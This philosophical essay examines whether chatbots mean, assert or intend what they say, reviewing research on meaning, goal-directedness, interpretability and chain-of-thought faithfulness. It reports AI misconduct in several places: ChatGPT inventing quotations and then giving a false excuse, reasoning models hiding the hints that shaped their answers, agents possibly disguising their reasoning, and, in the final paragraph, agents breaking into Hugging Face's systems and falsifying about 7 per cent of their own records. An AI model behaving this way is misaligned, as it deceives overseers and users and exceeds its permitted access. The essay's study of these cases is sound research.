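Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots' sentences are meaningful and see no need to credit chatbots with intentions. They argue that meaning does not require communicative intentions, even when the speaker is a person. In one of their examples, a doctor has Mary in mind but points at the room that Jane is now in, and a nurse who treats Jane has followed his instructions. In another, the doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to the nurse. If she carries out a test at four, she has followed an instruction, even though he never meant to give her one.

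People also utter the wrong word by accident. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", loses the point because what she said is false. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word keeps its ordinary meaning as long as the speaker's brain selects that word from its store, whatever the speaker intended. They argue that a chatbot also selects words from a store, and that its words trace back through other people's use to their origins, just as the contestant's do. They compare the chatbot to a chess computer, whose moves count as chess moves even though it does not intentionally follow the rules.

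This view can also explain the case of Sita without mentioning an intention to communicate. Her statement is false because the word she selected was the one for the animal.

Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language also settle what a pronoun refers to, even though "she" can refer to almost any woman. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers could easily guess that the writer meant Thatcher, but they still find the sentence odd, as if the writer had called Reagan "her". This suggests that a rule connects the pronoun with Reagan regardless of the writer's intention.

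But another of their examples has two readings: "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." Liz may be retaliating against Phil or joining him against Stanley. Their rules determine whom "him" refers to once we know which of these the sentence describes. Something must determine that first, and the speaker's intention is the obvious candidate.

New names are also difficult for this account. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who gives the same description of Marion Starlight but is thinking of Paul Barras, another French revolutionary, and has misremembered his life. They hold that what the friend says is still about Robespierre. But if we guessed "Robespierre", the friend would tell us we were wrong, and once we had checked the facts we would probably say he had made mistakes about Barras. Luke's text was about Peano even though what he said was true of Gödel, and it is not clear why the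 case of Marion Starlight should be different.

The slips and accidents show that a sentence can mean something its speaker did not intend. But the doctor and the quiz contestant speak a language that other people use to say what they mean. On Lewis's account, a language's conventions depend on people's expectations about each other, and Stone and Stojnić say only that chatbots act in accordance with such conventions, not that they take part in them. A Gricean can therefore give up the claim that every meaningful sentence needs an intention behind it, and still hold that English words have their meanings because of what people have meant by them. Chatbots are a counterexample only to the first claim, and Grice's programme needs the second to explain sentence meaning.

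### Who answers for the sentence?

A sentence can have a meaning without anyone asserting it, as when an actor speaks a line. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot itself asserts anything.

We can more easily say who is speaking when a simpler program produces the text. Engineers who build systems that turn weather data into written forecasts decide which data will lead to which sentences. We can therefore treat such a program as speaking for the people who built and run it. The engineers who build a chatbot do not choose the content of its answers in this way. For example, nobody at OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT should call Guinzburg's essay "stunning".

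Habermas holds that a speaker makes validity claims to truth, rightness and truthfulness, and that a hearer may challenge any of them. Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT had the outward form of such an exchange. She asked how it would know which pieces were best, and it replied that it would read them as an editor would, and insisted on this when she questioned it. When she pointed out that it had invented quotations, it produced an apology and explained that it could not open some of her links. This explanation was also false, because it implied that ChatGPT had read the other pieces.

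Guinzburg could check whether the quotations were in her essays without knowing what had produced them, so a reader can treat a chatbot's sentence as a claim to truth. Truthfulness is harder to attribute, because a speaker is truthful only if she says what she thinks. As Stone and Stojnić observe, "stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own judgement of something she knows at first hand, but ChatGPT had not opened the essay it called stunning. If a friend had praised the essay without opening it, Guinzburg could have asked what he really thought and watched whether he recommended the essay to others. It is doubtful that ChatGPT had an opinion that its later behaviour could reveal.

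Bender and her colleagues warned that readers assume someone is accountable for what a text says. With a chatbot's text, someone often is, because a person has used it. A lawyer who submits a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented must answer to the judge. By submitting the brief, he claims that the cases exist, even though he did not write the sentence that cites them.

To raise a claim itself, a chatbot seems to need to do more than produce reasons when a user asks for them. The claim would have to rest on those reasons, and withdrawing it would have to change what the system went on to say and do. ChatGPT's apology met neither condition, since it came with another false account of what the system had read. A better system might meet both, but we could still ask whether it could lose anything by being wrong, as a speaker can lose people's trust.

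### The octopus

A chatbot might produce meaningful sentences without understanding either its own sentences or ours. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn to understand it. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They thought a system trained only on the expressions has no way to learn what speakers intend by them.

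They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which messages usually follow which. Later it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, a compliment is an adequate reply. Then a bear attacks her. She has only some sticks, and asks how to defend herself. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

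The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about understanding. The prediction looks less plausible now that chatbots can give detailed advice about bears, but they have learned from a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. The quality of their advice neither proves nor refutes the claim that text alone cannot give a system understanding. Many chatbots now learn from images too, so an argument about text alone does not apply to them directly.

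Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text is more than bare form because its words already have a history of referring to things. But this addresses whether the model's words refer, not whether the model understands them. In their example, Luke can refer to Peano even though his friend would not credit him with understanding much about Peano.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied differently in 2022, arguing that meanings consist largely in how concepts are related to each other, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Someone who understands "and", for example, will infer from "It is cold and wet" that it is cold. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on can have the same structure, yet the circuit does not mean "and". Their example is a good reason not to judge by one word, but it is less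 persuasive against a system that handles thousands of related words consistently. One can still ask whether any number of such relations would amount to knowing what a bear is.

### Testing whether a model grasps what people want

A good answer does not prove that a model has understood the question, because the wording may resemble something in its training text. Kunievsky and Evans therefore tested whether models respond to the purpose of a request or to its phrasing. They took requests about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning, and translated each one through a series of very different languages and back into English. This changed the wording but was supposed to preserve the purpose. They then compared the answers of five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families.

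Their method divides the variation in a model's answers into three shares, which add up to 1. One share comes from differences in purpose, another from differences in wording, and the third is what remains when a model gives different answers to exactly the same words. Suppose that a model answers two travel questions, each worded in two ways, and always gives the same number of minutes for the same wording:

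| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How long does it take to change terminals?** | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| **How early should I arrive for my flight?** | 80 | 100 | 90 |

The average of all four answers is 60, and their variance, the average squared distance from 60, is 1,000. The average for each question is 30 away from 60, so purpose accounts for 30², or 900, of the variance. Each answer is 10 away from the average for its own question, so wording accounts for the other 100. The model's share for purpose is therefore 0.9, and its share for wording is 0.1. A model that fully grasped what the traveller wanted would have a share of 0 for wording.

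Kunievsky and Evans found that, within each family, larger models usually had a higher share for purpose, though the improvement was often modest and did not appear in every area. Larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The shares for purpose and wording can both rise if a larger model varies less when it answers the same words again.

The study covers only five models from two families, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general. It also measures whether answers are consistent, not whether they are right. In Kunievsky and Evans's example, a model that knows only economic data from 2020 passes if it gives the same outdated answer to several phrasings of a question about 2023. They accept this because they want to separate understanding a question from knowing the answer. But a model that misunderstood the traveller in the same way every time would also pass.

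A high score is evidence that a model's answers depend on more than phrasing, but not that the model recognises an intention in Grice's sense, because the test keeps a request's purpose the same by keeping its meaning the same. A nurse who knew that Mary and Jane had swapped rooms would respond to the doctor's instruction by asking whether he meant Mary. To find out whether a model can do this, researchers would need cases where what a speaker says doesn't match their purpose, and a way to identify that purpose without relying on the words.

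## What it would take to attribute intentions to an artificial agent

A program's purpose is easier to identify without relying on its words if the program also acts. Companies now connect language models to software so that the models can run code, buy things or use a browser over many steps, and they call these systems agents. Whether such a system intends anything depends on what an intention requires.

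Suppose an auction house has a robot porter that fetches clocks from a storeroom. Philosophers and computer scientists have suggested conditions for attributing intentions to such a machine, some more demanding than others.

| What an intention might require | Evidence that the porter intends to fetch the clock |
|---|---|
| **A goal that predicts behaviour** | It reaches the clock much more often than it would by moving at random |
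| **Behaviour that adapts** | It changes direction when its old movements no longer lead to the clock |
| **An internal state that represents the goal and causes the behaviour** | If engineers alter the state that represents the clock, the porter goes somewhere else |
| **Commitment to a plan** | Once it has settled on the clock, it works out how to get there and turns down jobs that would get in the way |
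| **Giving and answering for reasons** | It can say why it is fetching the clock, and stops if its reason turns out to be mistaken |

A system need not meet these conditions in order. A chatbot may be fluent at giving reasons but poor at keeping to a plan.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Suppose that the porter starts each morning in the middle of a corridor. The clock is at the left or the right end, with equal probability, and the porter can see which. An observer imagines a range of porters, from one that always heads for the clock, through one that moves at random, to one that always heads away from it. She finds the imaginary porter that best predicts what the real one does, and compares its predictions with a coin toss:

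score = average of ln(probability the best imaginary porter gives to the real porter's choice) − ln(½)

If the real porter heads for the clock 80 per cent of the time, the best imaginary porter does so equally often. The average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Subtracting ln(½), or −0.69, gives a score of 0.19.

| How often the porter heads for the clock | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
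| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A porter that always runs away from the clock scores as high as one that always fetches it, because the clock's position predicts both porters' movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could instead give the porter that runs away a negative score. A porter whose movements cannot affect whether it gets the clock always scores 0.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to a target area. Enlarging the area lowered the best route's score, because many aimless routes would also have reached it.

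The observer's choice of goal can matter even more. If a porter follows a fixed routine, the observer can define its goal as making exactly those movements, which gives it the highest possible score for goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A useful measurement would have to specify some effect of the text as the goal, such as getting a user to book a flight.

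### What the system would do if things were different

Under the causal test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock isn't trying to stop the water, and it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

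Now suppose the porter cannot see the clock, which is in the right-hand room nine days in ten. The floor is slippery, so one time in four the porter slides the opposite way from how it steers. If it steers right, it finds the clock with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it steers left, the probability is 0.30. Someone then swaps the wiring to its wheels, so it goes the opposite way three times in four. After that, steering right succeeds with probability 0.30 and steering left with probability 0.70.

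A porter that merely steers right every day behaves the same as one that steers right to get the clock, until someone changes the wiring so that getting the clock requires steering left. Then only the second porter starts to steer left. It first needs a chance to discover the change, for example by trying several times, just as the man on the number 9 bus has to know that the company has changed the route.

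An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to the consequences of actions, but the finished program usually doesn't.

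Language models complicate this. Developers usually stop changing a model's internal settings after training, but the model can still respond to a change that a user describes. It may therefore pass the test in conversation without learning anything permanently.

### Which effects does it intend?

The porter knocks over a lamp on its way to the clock. It may be an agent by Kenton's test, but the test does not determine whether it intended to break the lamp. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to produce that outcome.

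Suppose the porter assigns a value of 10 to having the clock in the saleroom, 2 to the battery power the trip would use, and 0 to what happens to the lamp.

| | Value of making the trip | Value of staying put |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing is guaranteed** | 8 | 0 |
| **The clock will arrive anyway** | 8 | 10 |
| **The lamp will break anyway** | 8 | 0 |

The porter would have no reason to make the trip if the clock were going to arrive anyway, so it intends to bring the clock. It would still make the trip if the lamp were going to break anyway, so it does not intend to break the lamp. The definition also covers means. If the storeroom door were going to open by itself, the porter would not need to open it, so it intends to open the door.

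An agent may have more than one reason. If the trip also delivers a letter worth 3 to the porter, the trip is worth 11. Guaranteeing the clock makes staying put worth 10, and guaranteeing the letter makes it worth 3, so neither is enough. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 13. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes, *Y*, for which

value of the action taken ≤ value of some alternative, with *Y* guaranteed

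They require that no smaller set would do. Otherwise the broken lamp could count as intended just because someone listed it with the clock and the letter.

This calculation uses the values the agent expects, given its own beliefs. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him in this way, just as Oedipus did not intend to strike his father.

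Researchers cannot directly observe what a real machine values, so they can use a behavioural version of the definition. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the system always makes the best choice however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but few real systems are that reliable.

The behavioural test works well on a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it carried on to the far right, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course. Someone who had watched the two programs play only with the coin at the far right could not have told them apart.

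Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at once, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. This is what one would expect if it intended the user to say "banana".

Another of their examples is less convincing. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. A researcher can guarantee an outcome in a conversation only by saying something, and her words may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

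### Measuring language models

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate this from a lack of effort. They compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

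In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were unreliable. In a separate task, the researchers tested how accurately the model could measure a block when it had nothing else to do. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, a model should average 18 cm given how accurately it measures, and its towers actually average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

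Most of the eight models scored below the maximum. They often took too few measurements, although they could measure well enough when that was the whole task. Telling them to try harder helped only somewhat. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and the models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems people use today. A low score also doesn't show why a model stopped early. The model might have had no goal, or it might have been trained to give short answers.

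Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn with text. The model saw the whole maze and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated a maze or swapped its start and finish. This suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

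The researchers then put a key in some mazes. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time.

The model may have taken the detour because it had learned from its training text that keys in mazes usually open something, rather than because it had acquired a desire for keys. A person who has played many video games might pick up a key for the same reason. One could apply Ward's test by telling the model that it already has the key and seeing whether it still takes the detour.

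### Looking inside

Unlike Davidson's interpreter, engineers can examine what happens inside an artificial agent. Arghal and colleagues used probes, small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity, to recover a rough map of the maze the model was moving through, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Its activity contained more information about the layout and later steps before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next step afterwards.

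A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers also have to change the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. A team at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet and found that it represented the word "rabbit", as a possible last word, before it began the second line. When they suppressed this representation, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The representation therefore helped cause the original line, which is the kind of evidence the third condition requires.

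Even if a probe finds that the porter represents the clock at the left end of the corridor, we would not know what attitude the porter has. It might believe the clock is there, want it there, or fear it may be there. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) hopes to settle such questions by "thought logging". A thought logger would take the facts about a system's algorithm, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list its propositional attitudes over time. Chalmers would like some versions to list the system's reasons too, or the mechanisms behind each attitude. For humans we have only piecemeal versions of this, based largely on behaviour.

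The logger would need a rule for deciding which of the porter's internal states count as beliefs and which as desires. The obvious rule classifies them by what they do. A state that guides the porter to the clock's actual position works like a belief, and one that keeps it moving until the clock is in the saleroom works like a desire. But the logger's designer then has to decide what it would be reasonable for a porter with those attitudes to do. Access to the porter's internal states gives her much better evidence than Davidson's interpreter had, but she still has to interpret it.

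### Commitment

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a belief and a desire. A woman may want both to go to an auction on Saturday and to visit her sister. Once she intends to go to the auction, she has settled the matter and does not reconsider it every time she thinks of her sister. She works out which train to catch and turns down a lunch invitation that would make her late.

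Bratman thought that people need to commit to plans because they have too little time and knowledge to decide everything afresh, and must coordinate with others and with their own future actions. Plans can be partial, since a person can intend to take a trip before choosing a train. They also have to be consistent. Bratman imagines a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The man knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. It makes sense for him to try for both, since that improves his chance of hitting one. But he cannot sensibly intend to hit both, so trying to hit a target is not always intending to hit it.

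Ward and colleagues say that their definition includes commitment because it applies to an agent's choice of policy, which covers its future decisions. This commitment is weak, because the porter's policy could be to abandon the clock whenever a slightly more valuable errand comes up. The porter could follow that policy perfectly without ever settling on anything in Bratman's sense.

Persistence is some evidence of commitment. In one test by Everitt and colleagues, a tower fell while a model was building it, and the model could give up or start again. But a system may also persist because it is stuck. They warn that language models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat the same measurement. To show commitment, the porter would have to look for another way when an obstacle blocks its usual route, and stop when someone tells it that the sale is over.

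Chatbots can sound committed when they are not. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave an example in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, and a user tries to guess it in 20 questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not settled on one at the start. A system that wrote down its choice and consulted it later would do better, and many agents now keep such notes. For Bratman's purposes, it may not matter whether a plan is in an agent's head or in its notes, as long as it guides what the agent does next.

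### One mind or many characters

Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. The same model can write as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a murderer, depending on the prompt. If the model seems to want something, that desire may belong to the character, and a different prompt could produce a character that wants the opposite.

An actor playing Macbeth intends to say his lines, not to kill Duncan. A chatbot resembles him only if something plays the chatbot's character and has aims of its own. Otherwise the comparison fails, and the character's apparent aims may be the only ones there are. One could attribute those aims to the model, to the character, or to the system in a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) connects this question of how to count minds with "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that correspond to character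 traits.

The objection is strongest against attributing lasting desires to a model, and weaker against attributing an intention to a particular agent during a particular task. If an agent playing a reckless collector has access to a bank account, it can really buy a clock. As long as it keeps to the part, asking what the collector would do is a good way to predict what the agent will do next.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and give a partly favourable answer. They divide the question in two. They argue that the models have internal representations of the world on each of the main philosophical theories of representation, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They add that the answer may matter morally, because on one view we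 harm someone by frustrating her desires.

In a later manuscript, *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the second part through interpretationism, the kind of view that Davidson and Dennett held. Interpretationism lets one attribute desires to ChatGPT without first finding them among its parts, but the interpretation has to fit a wide range of behaviour. A desire to help users, for example, explains why a chatbot answers questions, but not why it sometimes praises essays it has not read. An interpreter could add a desire to please, or conclude that the chatbot has no stable desires. To decide, she would need to see how it behaves when helping and pleasing lead to different answers.

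### Does it help to ask?

A person usually knows why he is doing something, such as fetching a clock, and Anscombe's question "Why?" relies on this. A language model can answer the question too, but its answer may be like that of MacIntyre's hypnotised man, who sincerely said that he had left the room for fresh air, although he would have left anyway. Before we accept a model's answer, we need to know whether the reason it gives made a difference to what it did.

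Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what produced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was included, the hint had evidently made a difference. They then checked whether the hint was mentioned in the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before it answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. These rates may be higher or lower in newer models, but the result shows that a plausible chain of thought can leave out what produced the answer.

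A model can also give a false account of how it did something. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which includes the couplet study, also traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. It correctly reported that it was adding but misdescribed its method. People also misdescribe how they think, so this error does not show that the model had no purpose.

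Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, looked for more direct self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the most favourable settings, and rarely claimed to notice anything when he had inserted nothing. Its reports were therefore not just guesses, but it missed most of the inserted concepts.

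Follow-up questions help less than they would with a person. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, probably because the people who rate their answers like agreement. If an engineer asks the porter whether it broke the lamp on purpose, a "yes" may reflect how she asked more than what it intended.

A chain of thought is better evidence of intention than a later explanation, because the model writes it before acting and can use it to decide what to do. In a variation on the banana test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey". It hinted at monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said the word. Its words and behaviour support each other, but either could mislead on its own. An agent that expects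 someone to read its reasoning may also have a motive to disguise it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It judged that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how their test was scored. The investigators relied on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and chains of thought. However, the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records.
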